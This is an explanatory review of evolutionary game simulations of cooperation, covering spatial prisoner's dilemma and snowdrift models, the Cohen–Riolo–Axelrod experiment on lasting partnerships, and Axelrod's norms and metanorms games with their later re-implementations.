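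Chance in copying affected the results much more than timing, which made surprisingly little difference. With four neighbours and the proportional rule, cooperators could hardly survive in the prisoner's dilemma. Even under the milder random rule, some clusters that had been stable when everyone copied the best scorer broke up. It therefore matters how people actually choose whom to copy, and later experiments placed people on grids to find out.

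Hauert's evidence on timing comes from runs that may have been too short to show a slow decline. He let each simulation run for 24 generations and averaged the results over the next 24, but the collapse that Huberman and Glance observed took about a hundred. He acknowledged that some populations take extremely long to settle and that his method tends to overestimate the rarer strategy.

The payoffs can matter more than either timing or copying. Hauert concluded that players without memory all end up defecting under Axelrod's usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein calculated average scores under these payoffs for a grid where each player has four neighbours. A cooperator averages at most 3 points, when all its neighbours cooperate. A defector averages 3 with only two cooperating neighbours and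 4 with three. But when Schweitzer and colleagues lowered T to 3.5 and P to 0.5, a population that started half cooperative ended with a majority of cooperators.

The grid thus supports cooperation less than Nowak and May's pictures suggest. With Axelrod's payoffs, even a minority of Tit for Tat players can outscore defectors in the four-move game, but a grid alone does not let players who cannot retaliate do the same. Doebeli and Hauert likewise describe the range of payoffs in which such cooperators survive as rather small, and mathematicians later used the number of neighbours to derive a simple limit for some update rules.

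All these models also assume that players copy the same people they play with. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), relaxed that assumption in a model where players can cooperate to any degree. Each player makes an investment that lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's. When players played with and copied only their eight nearest neighbours, the average investment rose from almost nothing to a considerable level. This level was about the same whether players revised their behaviour together or at separate, random times.

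Cooperation collapsed when Ifti and colleagues made the neighbourhood players copied from larger or smaller than the one they played in, even by one ring of cells. Cooperation also nearly disappeared when both neighbourhoods extended five cells in every direction, giving each player 120 neighbours. The first result is the bigger problem for applying grid models to norms, because people often imitate others they have no dealings with.

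### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma used in the simulations so far, a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Each would most like the other to do all the shoveling, but if the other refuses, shoveling alone is better than not getting home.

Let g be the value to each driver of getting home and c the cost of clearing the road, with g greater than c. If both shovel, they share the work and get g − c/2 each. If only one does, that driver gets g − c and the other gets g. If neither does, both get 0. With g = 5 and c = 4, the payoffs are:

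| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Player shovels | 3 | 1 |
| Player stays in the car | 5 | 0 |

These are Axelrod's numbers with the two lowest exchanged. This change lets cooperation survive without repeated play or a grid. In a randomly mixing population with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator averages 3x + (1 − x) and a defector 5x. The averages are equal when x is one third. Cooperators do better than defectors and increase when they are rarer than that, and they decline when they are more common. The general formula for the stable share is 1 − c/(2g − c). The dilemma remains because everyone averages about 1.67 points at the stable share, whereas universal cooperation would give them 3.

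Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that a grid often reduces cooperation in this game, even though cooperation is easier to sustain here. In a later review, they explain that a grid raises the share of cooperators when shovelling takes little effort compared with its benefit. When the effort is moderate, the share falls below its level under random mixing, and when the effort is high, cooperators die out.

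The difference comes from the shape of the clusters. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact groups. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so cooperators do well among defectors and spread through them in thin branches. Nearly every cooperator in a branch touches several defectors, who exploit it, so fewer cooperators survive than under random mixing.

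EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, describes the contrast between the two games as very robust, unaffected by the timing of updates or a change to triangular or hexagonal grids. That applies to players who always cooperate or always defect and who copy better-scoring neighbours with some randomness. Another EvoLudo page describes players who each cooperate with a certain probability. When these players updated simultaneously, the grid lowered their average probability of cooperating to about 10 percent, from 30 percent under random mixing with the same payoffs. When they updated one at a time, the grid raised cooperation.

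The starting population can also reverse the result, so the "often" in Hauert and Doebeli's conclusion matters. In Hauert's earlier tests, some snowdrift populations that began with 80 percent cooperators ended up more cooperative on a grid where each player had eight neighbours than under random mixing.

### Which results hold up

The most robust finding is that unconditional cooperators can last on a grid in a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation to defect is low enough. This holds whether players update simultaneously or one at a time, and for several ways of copying, although randomness narrows the range of payoffs at which cooperators last. The endlessly changing symmetrical patterns appear only when players update simultaneously and always copy the best scorer. Results from the snowdrift game show that grids do not favour cooperation in general.

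It is also unclear which feature of a grid helps cooperation in the cases where a grid does help. A player on a grid keeps the same partners, and those partners tend to be close to one another. Ifti and colleagues found that cooperation could survive with about ten times as many partners per player in clustered networks as in random ones, which suggests that closeness matters. But Doebeli and Hauert cite simulations of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators survived over a wider range of payoffs when each player's fixed partners came from anywhere in the population than when they were neighbours on a grid.

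## The experiment on lasting and changing partners

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a grid helps cooperation because partnerships last, which they call context preservation, or because agents' circles of partners overlap, which they call clustering. They compared populations that had both features, neither, or context preservation alone.

They also wanted to account for cooperation that the shadow of the future does not explain. In that explanation, the same two players keep meeting, and neither changes strategy while they play. But securities traders maintain trustworthy practices in the trading pit even though their strategies change rapidly, and the norms of universities and legislatures outlast many of their members.

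### The design

Each simulated population has 256 agents. Each period, every agent chooses four others and plays a four-move game with each, for the usual payoffs. Other agents also choose it, so it plays eight games per period on average. No strategy depends on the move number, so Cohen and colleagues treat four moves as equivalent to w = 0.75 in Axelrod's earlier model, where the average game would last 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 moves.

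At the start of a run, the probabilities p and q each take sixteen evenly spaced values from 1/32 to 31/32, and each of the 256 agents has a different combination. Each agent's y starts equal to its p. Because the strategies are spread evenly, the four possible outcomes of a move are equally common in the first period, and the average score is 2.25 points per move.

After each period, all agents decide at the same time whether to copy the best scorer they have just played. An agent has a 10 percent chance of comparing the scores incorrectly. Then each of its three probabilities has a 10 percent chance of changing by a random amount. The change follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, but the probability always stays between 0 and 1.

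These errors are large and frequent. In every period, each agent has about a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of its three probabilities is disturbed, so errors affect about 69 agents. To last, cooperation must withstand a constant supply of new strategies, including some that exploit cooperators and others that are easy to exploit.

Cohen and colleagues carried out 30 runs of 2,500 periods each for every way of assigning partners. They count a population as highly cooperative when its average score is above 2.3, a modest standard just over the 2.25 of a random start. Two players average 3 points each on a move if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so an average of 2.3 means that agents cooperate on somewhere between 43 and 65 percent of their moves.

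### Four ways of assigning partners

Under random mixing, every agent chooses four partners at random each period. On the grid, each agent has a permanent place on a 16-by-16 square with opposite edges joined, and its partners are the four agents next to it. Because neighbours choose each other, each pair plays two games per period.

To keep the grid's lasting partnerships but remove its clustering, Cohen and colleagues gave each agent four permanent partners from anywhere in the population. As on the grid, partnerships were mutual and each pair played twice per period. To check that the overlap had gone, the researchers counted the agents at each distance from a given agent. On a grid, an agent has 4 partners, 8 agents two steps away and 12 agents three steps away. In a typical network of fixed random partners, the average numbers were 4, 11.7 and 32.4, compared with 4, 12 and 36 if there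 were no overlap.

This still left a difference from random mixing, where agents usually play one game with each of about eight partners, and some agents play more games than others. About five of the 256 agents play only four games because nobody happens to choose them, while about 13 play twelve or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore added a fourth structure, in which agents choose partners as they do under random mixing but keep them for the whole run.

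The average scores below cover the last 1,000 periods of all 30 runs. The final column gives the share of time that populations spent at high cooperation after first reaching it.

| Structure | Lasting partners | Clustering | Average score | Runs reaching high cooperation | Time at high cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | no | no | 1.091 | 30% | 1.5% |
| Grid | yes | yes | 2.557 | 100% | 99.7% |
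| Fixed random partners, equal numbers | yes | no | 2.575 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fixed random partners, unequal numbers | yes | no | 2.480 | 100% | 94.2% |

### Persistence and clustering

The best test of persistence is the comparison between random mixing and fixed random partners in unequal numbers, because the two differ only in whether agents keep their partners. Keeping partners raised the average score from 1.091 to 2.480, and raised cooperation from at most 5 percent of moves to between 49 and 74 percent. Nine of the 30 randomly mixing populations passed 2.3, but none stayed above it for long.

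The best test of clustering compares the grid with fixed random partners, where each agent has the same number of partners as on the grid. The grid's average was slightly lower, at 2.557 against 2.575, a difference that is statistically reliable but too small to matter. Axelrod and colleagues report that populations also became cooperative about equally fast, taking an average of 24 periods to pass 2.3 on the grid and 26 with fixed random partners.

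Cooperation was a little less reliable when agents kept the same partners but had unequal numbers of them. Once cooperative, these populations spent about 6 percent of their time below the threshold, compared with half a percent when every agent had four partners. Cohen and colleagues consider the difference minor, and it is small relative to the effect of persistence. But it suggests that the number of partners, or how evenly they are distributed, has some effect of its own.

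In their 2002 paper, the three researchers changed the random condition so that every agent had exactly four mutual partners, whom the program reshuffled after each period. The average score was 1.098, and only one run in 30 passed the threshold, after 1,923 periods. This confirms that uneven numbers of partners did not cause the low cooperation under random mixing. The paper's scores for the grid and for fixed random partners are identical to those of 2001, so they probably come from the same runs rather than an independent replication.

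The evidence that clustering is unimportant is weaker than the evidence that persistence is important, because the grid in this experiment has only a limited kind of clustering. An agent's northern and eastern partners both play the agent to the north-east, but no two partners of the same agent ever play each other. In a village or an office, by contrast, many of a person's contacts deal with one another.

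The 2001 article also lacks a condition with clustering but no lasting partners, such as a grid on which agents change places after every period. Such a test could show whether clustering has an effect of its own. Cohen and colleagues do not rule out such an effect, and they mention small positive effects in other experiments. Ifti and colleagues found a much larger benefit from clustering, but in a model where players could not retaliate. Agents that can punish a defecting partner may depend less on other cooperators nearby.

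### Replacing some of the partners

Real relationships are rarely permanent or completely random, so Cohen and colleagues also tested cases in between. They started with agents whose partners were randomly chosen and fixed, with some agents having more partners than others. In each period, every chosen partner had a certain chance of being absent. If one was absent, the agent played a randomly chosen stranger instead, and the usual partner could return in the next period.

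| Chance of replacing each partner | Average score | Runs reaching high cooperation | Time at high cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.480 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 2.385 | 100% | 84.4% |
| 30% | 2.100 | 100% | 40.2% |
| 50% | 1.257 | 93% | 6.1% |
| 100% (random mixing) | 1.091 | 30% | 1.5% |

Replacing 10 percent of the partners made little difference. Cooperation became much less secure when 30 percent were replaced and collapsed when 50 percent were. The average score at 30 percent is misleading because populations alternated between long stretches of high and low cooperation rather than settling at a medium level.

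When partnerships held 50 percent of the time, 28 of the 30 populations still became highly cooperative at some point, but they spent only 6 percent of their later time in that state. This much stability was usually enough for cooperation to begin but not to last. Measuring only whether cooperation ever appeared would have shown almost no difference between this condition and permanent partnerships.

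Turnover in the simulation differs from turnover in real communities, so the collapse doesn't show how much turnover a community can stand in general. In the simulation, a partner who is absent in one period may be back in the next, so even at 50 percent an agent plays each of its usual partners about half the time. When a senator retires or a colleague changes jobs, the relationship usually ends, and permanent replacement might cause a collapse at a different rate of turnover. The simulation also has no newcomers who bring habits from elsewhere, although an agent that changes its strategy can represent a position that someone new has filled.

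Replacing a partner also changes whom an agent can copy, because agents copy only from those they have just played. The experiment therefore cannot show whether cooperation needs lasting partners to play with, lasting partners to copy, or both. Cooperation collapsed when Ifti and colleagues separated whom agents played from whom they copied on a grid, but it might not collapse among agents that can retaliate.

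### Distant and electronic ties

The researchers thought their result mattered for an old worry about modern life. In 1887 the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies described the decline of close-knit community, and by 2000 many writers feared that telephones and the internet were speeding it up. When people deal with each other at a distance, their contacts overlap less than those of people in a small town, so cooperation should decline if it depends on that overlap.

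Axelrod and colleagues disagree. They compare their random network to a large corporation whose employees communicate mainly electronically, and argue that such a network can support cooperation as well as a neighbourhood can if its links last. They connect this to social capital, the political scientist Robert Putnam's term for social networks and the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that arise from them. They conclude that "social capital can flourish" where distant relationships are stable.

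The simulation supports part of this argument by showing that reciprocity does not require physical closeness, since the agents with fixed random partners have no location. If online cooperation fails, distance alone is therefore not enough to explain it. But the simulation provides no evidence about how stable online relationships are, and its agents cannot leave a partner who treats them badly, whereas people online often can.

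The model also leaves out reputation, an important reason why overlapping contacts might help people cooperate. In a small town, a person who cheats one neighbour may lose the trust of others who hear about it. The simulated agents have no information about how a partner has treated anyone else, so clustering cannot help them in this way. The finding that agents do equally well without clustering is therefore weak evidence that people would. Websites that publish ratings of buyers and sellers give strangers some of this information, but spreading reputations is a different remedy from keeping the same partners.

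### How far the result extends

The "existence proof" in the 2001 article covers a narrow range of conditions. Cohen and colleagues studied several ways for agents to change their strategies but report only one. The error rates, payoffs and length of the games never vary. But they tried larger populations, of up to 4,096 agents, and found very similar overall results.

In *Simulating Evolutionary Games*, Isaac (2008) shows that the length of a game and its payoffs can matter a great deal. His players use only the eight strategies in which y, p and q are each 0 or 1, and they copy without error. Suppose two neighbouring Tit for Tat players are on a grid where everyone else always defects. In a four-move game, each Tit for Tat player earns 12 points from the other and 3 from each of its three defecting neighbours, for a total of 21. A defector next to one of them earns 8 points from it and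 4 from each of its other three neighbours, for a total of 20. The defector therefore switches to Tit for Tat, and cooperation spreads.

With three-move games, the Tit for Tat players earn 15 points each and the neighbouring defectors earn 16, so the pair disappears. The pair also fails in four-move games if the payoff for mutual defection, P, rises from 1 to above 7/6. A square of four Tit for Tat players can still spread until P reaches 19/9, or about 2.1, but Isaac found that it became harder for Tit for Tat to take over the grid as P increased.

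The same calculation applies to two Tit for Tat partners in a fixed random network, provided that every agent has four partners and no defector is a partner of both. This helps explain why such a network can do as well as a grid, but the results of both the network and the grid may be sensitive to small changes in the game. The calculation is less decisive for Cohen and colleagues' populations, where errors keep producing new strategies and a new pair may soon appear after one fails.

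Anyone who wants to test other settings has to rebuild the model. An online catalogue run by CoMSES, a network of researchers who build computer models, lists no code for the 2002 paper by Axelrod and colleagues. The 2001 article outlines the program, but its main text describes random changes to strategies only during copying, while its appendix also allows them in agents that keep their own strategies. A model built from the main text alone would therefore produce fewer new strategies.

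### Cooperation under random mixing

Cooperation does not always require lasting partnerships. The 1999 working paper by Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, *The Emergence of Social Organization in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, covers a wider set of experiments than the article. The researchers varied the available strategies, how agents met and how strategies changed over time. They found, to their surprise, that high levels of cooperation could arise even among randomly mixing agents, if the agents used simple deterministic strategies and updated them with a kind of evolutionary algorithm.

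This is less surprising given two other findings. Tit for Tat does better than Always Defect when only a little over a fifth of a randomly mixing population plays it, and reciprocity became established in Axelrod's evolving populations of twenty, where everyone played everyone else. Cohen and colleagues regard that arrangement as equivalent to random mixing, since no agent meets some partners more often than others.

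Simple deterministic strategies are not enough on their own for cooperation. Isaac ran a population in which 400 players, divided equally among his eight strategies, met in random pairs. Within ten rounds, all of them were defecting on every move. His copying rule helps explain this. Each player met only one partner per round and adopted the strategy of whichever of the two had scored higher, with ties decided at random. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner, so players could switch to it only after a tie.

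In Cohen and colleagues' article, by contrast, agents compare averages over several games. A Tit for Tat agent that loses narrowly to a defector can still have the higher average, because it does well with its other partners. Isaac's randomly paired players had only one partner in a round, so his comparison of random pairs with a grid changes both the number of partners and how long players keep them. It therefore cannot show how much of the grid's advantage comes from keeping the same neighbours.

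The working paper's exception limits what anyone can infer from cooperation in a real group. Other ways of choosing and spreading strategies can also sustain cooperation, so finding it among people who rarely meet the same partners does not refute the model, and finding it among people with stable partners does not show that the stability caused it. The strongest evidence for context preservation comes from changing whether partnerships last while holding everything else constant, and the result applies most directly to agents that learn in the way the article describes.

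## How lasting partnerships restore cooperation

Cohen and colleagues followed their simulations period by period to find where populations with lasting partners diverge from those that mix randomly. Both start with the same strategies, and cooperation collapses at first. Cooperators then reappear by chance in both, and defectors exploit them. Cooperation recovers afterwards only where agents keep their partners.

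### Collapse and chance bursts

The simulation starts with strategies spread evenly, which gives an average of 2.25 points per move and favors defection. Partners cooperate about half the time whatever an agent does, so an agent that always defects averages 3 points and one that always cooperates averages 1.5. Agents copy the best scorers they meet, so both p and q fall. Under random mixing, the average score soon drops close to 1 and stays there apart from brief spikes. With lasting partners, it drops less and starts to rise again within the first fifty periods.

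The spikes begin with copying errors. Cohen and colleagues call a strategy friendly if it has a high p and provocable if it has a low q. Tit for Tat is both, while Always Defect is provocable but unfriendly. When nearly everyone defects, errors still produce a few friendly agents in every period. Most do badly and soon switch back, but occasionally two of them meet.

A calculation in the article shows why such a meeting matters. If the two friendly agents play like Tit for Tat and have the usual eight partners of random mixing, each averages 3 points per move with the other and 0.75 with each of seven defectors, for an average of about 1.03. Defectors that meet only each other average 1. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the friendly agents will probably keep their strategy and that about 90 percent of the 14 defectors they met will copy it, which would add 12 or 13 friendly agents in the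 next period.

But those 14 defectors did better than 8/8, because each of them exploited a friendly agent:

| Agent | Its eight games | Average per move |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly agent that met the other friendly agent | one at 3, seven at 0.75 | 8.25/8 = 1.03 |
| Defector that met only defectors | eight at 1 | 8/8 = 1 |
| Defector that met one friendly agent | one at 2, seven at 1 | 9/8 = 1.125 |

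Agents copy only those who scored higher than they did, so the 14 defectors should keep defecting and the two friendly agents should switch to defection, unless they misjudge the scores. A chance meeting of two Tit for Tat agents is therefore not enough to start a burst of cooperation under random mixing.

A burst of cooperation can start when three friendly agents meet. A friendly agent that meets two others and six defectors averages (2 × 3 + 6 × 0.75)/8 = 10.5/8, which beats the defectors' 9/8. Five or six of those defectors will copy it, so the next period starts with about eight friendly agents instead of three. Bursts are probably harder to start than the article suggests, but once one has started, it can grow in the way Cohen and colleagues describe, because friendly agents meet more often as their number rises.

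### Exploiting agents that do not retaliate

Among cooperators, an agent that never retaliates behaves exactly like Tit for Tat, because neither meets any defections. As cooperation spreads, copying errors can therefore raise q without immediately lowering agents' scores. This leaves the population open to defectors, who earn 5 points on every move against a partner that always cooperates.

The article's other calculation shows that a defector can outscore all eight of its partners when only two of them always cooperate and the other six play Tit for Tat. The defector averages (2 × 5 + 6 × 2)/8 = 2.75. Even if its Tit for Tat partners cooperate with everyone else they meet, they average only (0.75 + 7 × 3)/8, just under 2.72, and the two exploited agents average less. Cohen and colleagues infer that all eight will copy the defector.

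This conclusion also needs qualifying, because agents copy the best scorer they have met. A cooperator that met only other cooperators averages 3, and any agent that met both it and the defector would copy the cooperator. Two victims are enough only when defectors are still so common that few agents avoid them, as in the early stages of a burst. In a population that is otherwise fully cooperative, the defector needs three victims, which give it an average of 3.125. In both cases, a modest number of agents that do not retaliate can make defection the most successful strategy.

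Lasting partnerships do not prevent this. On the grid, or in a fixed network where each agent plays two games with each of four partners, a defector with two victims and two Tit for Tat partners averages (4 × 5 + 4 × 2)/8 = 3.5. All four partners will copy it. The two kinds of population begin to differ in the next period.

### The shadow of the adaptive future

With lasting partners, the successful defector faces four copies of itself, and its average falls from 3.5 to 1. Suppose everyone else plays Tit for Tat, nobody makes an error, and no agent except the original defector has more than one defector as a partner. Each copy plays two games with the original defector and six with Tit for Tat agents, for an average of 1.75. Its Tit for Tat partners average about 2.44, so it switches to their strategy. The original defector switches one period later, and no defectors remain. Under random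 mixing, the copies would have met new partners, some of whom might not have retaliated.

The same process helps cooperators. Isaac calculates that two Tit for Tat partners in a fixed network of defectors narrowly outscore their six defecting partners, which then copy them. In the next period, the original pair have only cooperating partners and average 3. Each of the six imitators has one cooperating partner, as the original two did, which is again enough for its defecting partners to copy it. Cooperation can spread this way from two agents to eight and then to 26.

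If a program reshuffles the partners after the first step, the eight Tit for Tat agents are spread among 248 defectors. The chance that no two of them meet is roughly 64 percent, and if none do, they all average 0.75 and go back to defecting. When Axelrod and colleagues reshuffled partners every period, a pair of cooperators had the same initial advantage as in a fixed network, but cooperation almost never became established because successful pairs no longer played with the agents that imitated them.

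Cohen and colleagues call this effect the shadow of the adaptive future. When an agent does well, its partners copy its strategy, so a successful cooperator ends up with cooperating partners and a successful defector with defecting ones. How well a newly copied strategy does depends on which strategies it meets in later periods, even though no agent foresees them. Cohen and colleagues connect their result to the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who treated the continuity of interaction over time as part of social structure.

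The ordinary shadow of the future, by contrast, works within a single game. Games last four moves in every condition, so this effect cannot explain why some populations cooperated and others did not.

But with these payoffs, cooperation depends on retaliation within games as well as on partnerships that last from one game to the next. Four moves give Tit for Tat three chances to retaliate, and Isaac's pair of Tit for Tat players died out when games had only three moves. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe four moves as too short for the ordinary shadow of the future to work effectively.

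### Evidence from the runs

These calculations leave out most of the errors that constantly disturb the simulated populations. To see how the populations behaved, the researchers plotted each population's average p on the horizontal axis and its average q on the vertical axis. They divided the plot into small squares and grouped the periods from all 30 runs by the square that the two averages fell in. An arrow from each square points to the average values of p and q one period later, and circles show where the populations spent their time.

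Under random mixing, the largest circles are in the lower left corner, near Always Defect. Along the bottom edge, where nearly all agents retaliate, small arrows point right as friendly strategies spread. Slightly higher up, where a few more agents fail to retaliate, the arrows point left because defectors exploit those agents. The arrows at that height also point left when agents replaced half of their partners each period, but they point right when agents replaced 10 percent or none.

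Populations with lasting partners spend most of their time in the lower right, near Tit for Tat. Axelrod and colleagues describe an anticlockwise cycle there. First q rises as unconditional cooperators become more common. Defectors exploit them, so p falls. Then q falls as the exploited strategies disappear, and p recovers. These swings are small, and the average score typically had a standard deviation of less than 0.08 points over the last 1,000 periods of a run.

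The contrast is clearest in periods when average p was between 0.30 and 0.35 and average q was between 0.05 and 0.10. From these similar starting points, average p fell by 0.016 by the next period under random mixing but rose by 0.052 with fixed random partners.

Cohen and colleagues then checked whether friendly agents in these periods were meeting other friendly agents, the kind of assortment that helps cooperators on a grid. Under random mixing, they found no significant relation between an agent's own p and the average p of its partners. With fixed partners, the regression had a slope of 0.158. As the graphs present it, an agent whose p was higher by 0.5 had partners whose average p was higher by about 0.08. (The article's text describes the regression the other way round.)

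The relation is highly significant but modest. The reported test statistic implies that an agent's own p accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in its partners' average. The effective sample is also smaller than the 5,376 data points suggest, because they come from 256 agents in just 21 of the 75,000 periods in the 30 runs, and agents that play and copy one another are not independent observations. The 7,168 points for random mixing come from just 28 periods. The opposite movements of average p probably rest on the same few periods. They illustrate the mechanism well, but the much larger difference in cooperation between the two sets of 30 runs is stronger evidence that lasting partnerships matter.

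### Copying partners and copying strangers

The explanation assumes that agents copy those they play with. If they copied strangers instead, a successful cooperator's imitators would appear all over the network, mostly among defectors. A successful defector could also keep exploiting the cooperators it plays with, since they would no longer copy it.

The experiment did not separate playing from copying, but simulations that separate them suggest that copying matters a great deal. In *The Localisation of Interaction and Learning in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hoffmann and Waring found that mutual cooperation increased when agents learned locally, while playing locally had an ambiguous effect. Local learning also seemed to keep the populations from becoming stable. In his later review, *Twenty Years on*, Hoffmann (2000) drew on another of his studies to argue that grids help cooperators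 because imitation is local, not because play is. On this account, cooperators at the edge of a cluster can copy the better scorers inside it.

If Hoffmann is right, agents with lasting partners may have cooperated mainly because the agents they could copy stayed the same. His evidence concerns how close agents are to those they play and copy, not how long those ties last, so it does not show whether this explanation is correct.

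Letting players copy others slightly farther away can even help cooperation. Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, simulated 40,000 players on a grid, each of whom always cooperated or always defected. Everyone played four neighbours, but the researchers varied how far away players could copy from. Cooperation improved most when players could also copy their next-nearest neighbours, and defectors died out at some low costs of cooperating. When players could copy anyone in the population, cooperators died out however small the cost if players updated one at a time, but some survived at very low costs if everyone updated together.

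In the model of Ifti and colleagues, by contrast, even a small mismatch between the players an individual plays with and those it copies ended cooperation. Wu and Wang point out that those players could cooperate to any degree, while players in their own model could only cooperate or defect. The copying rule and how strongly a player's score affects its chance of being copied may also matter. A small mismatch is therefore not always harmful, but learning from the whole population removes most or all of the benefit of playing locally.

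Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, studied players who play their four nearest neighbours but copy only their four diagonal ones. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, players on black squares play only those on white squares but copy only those on black. When cooperating lowered a player's own score by little enough, one colour became more cooperative than the other, and sudden bursts of defection caused very large swings. These usually ended with everyone on one colour cooperating and everyone on the other defecting. Successful defectors kept their victims because the victims copied other players. When players copy those they play, as is usual, a defector's imitators are also its partners and so lower its score.

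None of these models varies how long relationships last. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026) varied this by changing which neighbours each agent could copy, while keeping the network on which agents play fixed. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give each partner a benefit b, and agents cannot retaliate. The researchers looked for the ratio b/c above which one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

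They built networks from records of contacts in an office, a high school and a village. In all three, the required ratio was lower when the neighbours available to copy changed over time than when agents could always copy any of their partners. In further tests on artificial networks, changing the copying network often did no harm. But when the playing partners changed too, frequent changes could make cooperation harder or prevent selection from ever favouring it. This suggests that keeping the same playing partners matters more than keeping the same neighbours to copy.

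Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit to unequal access to information. On a grid where every agent had eight partners, the required ratio was 20.44 whether agents could copy all eight, six or four of them, as long as every agent could copy the same number. The ratio fell when some agents could copy more partners than others. However, agents in these tests could copy only their playing partners, so successful strategies still spread among those who played each other. The tests also assume that scores only slightly affect copying, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agents nearly always adopt a better scorer's strategy.

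A direct test for agents that can retaliate would need two more versions of the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. In one, agents would keep their partners but copy randomly chosen strangers. In the other, they would play strangers but always copy from the same four agents.

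## Simulations of punishment and group markers, and their re-implementation

In the two-player games described so far, an agent can punish a defector only by defecting in return. Many norms, however, protect a whole group. Someone who litters a park harms everyone a little, and anyone who notices may object. In a note on *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (2006) recalled being well aware that two-person games gave only a partial account. In the 1986 article of that name, he simulated agents that could give up some of their own payoff to punish a particular offender. In 2001 he, Riolo and Cohen published a model in which agents neither punish nor remember, but help others who resemble them. Other researchers have since rebuilt both models and found that the results depend heavily on details the original articles left unclear.

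### The norms game

Axelrod's norms game has 20 agents. Each has a boldness and a vengefulness, which range from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect. The probability d that any given other agent will see the defection is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent knows d and defects if its boldness is greater than d. Each agent that sees the defection punishes the defector with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

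| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | 3 to the defector, −1 to each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −9 to the defector, −2 to the punisher |

Suppose an agent with a boldness of 4/7 (about 0.57) gets a chance to defect, and each of the other 19 agents has a probability d = 0.3 of seeing it. The agent defects because 0.3 is less than 0.57. On average, 19 × 0.3 = 5.7 agents see it. Strategies are random at the start, so average vengefulness is about 0.5 and about 2.85 of the witnesses punish. The defector gains 3 points and loses 25.65 from being punished, while the other agents lose an average of 1.3 each, including the points lost by punishing.

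A generation lasts four rounds. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Each trait is encoded in three bits, and each bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping during copying.

At first boldness falls, because bold agents attract so much punishment. But punishing creates a second dilemma. A witness loses 2 points if it punishes and nothing if it doesn't, yet it benefits equally either way if defection becomes rarer. Vengeful agents therefore tend to score lower than others, and vengefulness declines as well.

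If average vengefulness is v and each other agent has a chance d of seeing a defection, a defector can expect 3 − 171dv points and each of the others −1 − 2dv, so the defector scores 4 − 169dv more than each of them. For an agent that always defects, d averages one half, so defecting is an advantage once v is below about 0.05. A bold mutant can then take over, and vengefulness has little chance of recovering. A lone vengeful agent among 19 constant defectors sees about half of their defections and loses 19 points a round by punishing them, while each defector loses only 4.5 from the punishment.

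Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. According to *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010), two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with low values of both, and one with the norm partly established. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Five mixed results are thin evidence for this conclusion, but later work confirmed it. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galán and Izquierdo (2005) ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

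### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a defection. If an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 agents other than itself and the defector has the same probability d of noticing. An agent that notices punishes with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, the punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

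In the earlier example, a witness still loses 2 points by punishing the defector. If it does not punish, it can expect 18 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.7 punishments, losing 24.3 points in total. Agents that rarely punish now do badly, so vengefulness rises while boldness falls. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, again of 100 generations each. He concluded that the metanorms game "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

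An agent also loses 2 points when it punishes a non-punisher, but the same dilemma doesn't reappear one level up because a single trait governs both kinds of punishment. No agent can punish defectors while ignoring those who let them off. Galán and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, since agents that obeyed the norm but left its enforcement to others would do better. Axelrod's result therefore depends on the assumption that people who confront offenders are just as willing to confront bystanders.

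### Longer runs and different assumptions

When Galán and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game for 100 generations, they also found that the norm almost always became established. But over a million generations, it collapsed in most of their 1,000 populations. Mahmoud and colleagues put the share at nearly 70 percent.

Starting conditions, which Axelrod thought decisive, stop mattering over such long periods. There are 64 possible strategies, so a population of 20 can be in 64²⁰ states, or about 10³⁶. Mutation can change any agent's strategy into any other, so every state has some chance, however small, of leading to every other state in one generation. In such a process, called an ergodic Markov chain, the share of time spent in each state over a long enough run is the same wherever the process starts. An online appendix, *Axelrod's metanorms models*, points out that this would not hold without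 mutation, because a population whose members all had the same strategy would never change. This result does not specify how long the run must be, and over 100 generations the starting conditions matter a great deal.

The norm can collapse because, once it succeeds, there are no defectors to punish. When every agent has a boldness of 0, all of them score 0 whatever their vengefulness. Average vengefulness then drifts as some agents happen to leave more copies than others. If a bold mutant appears when vengefulness has drifted low, few agents punish it and defection spreads.

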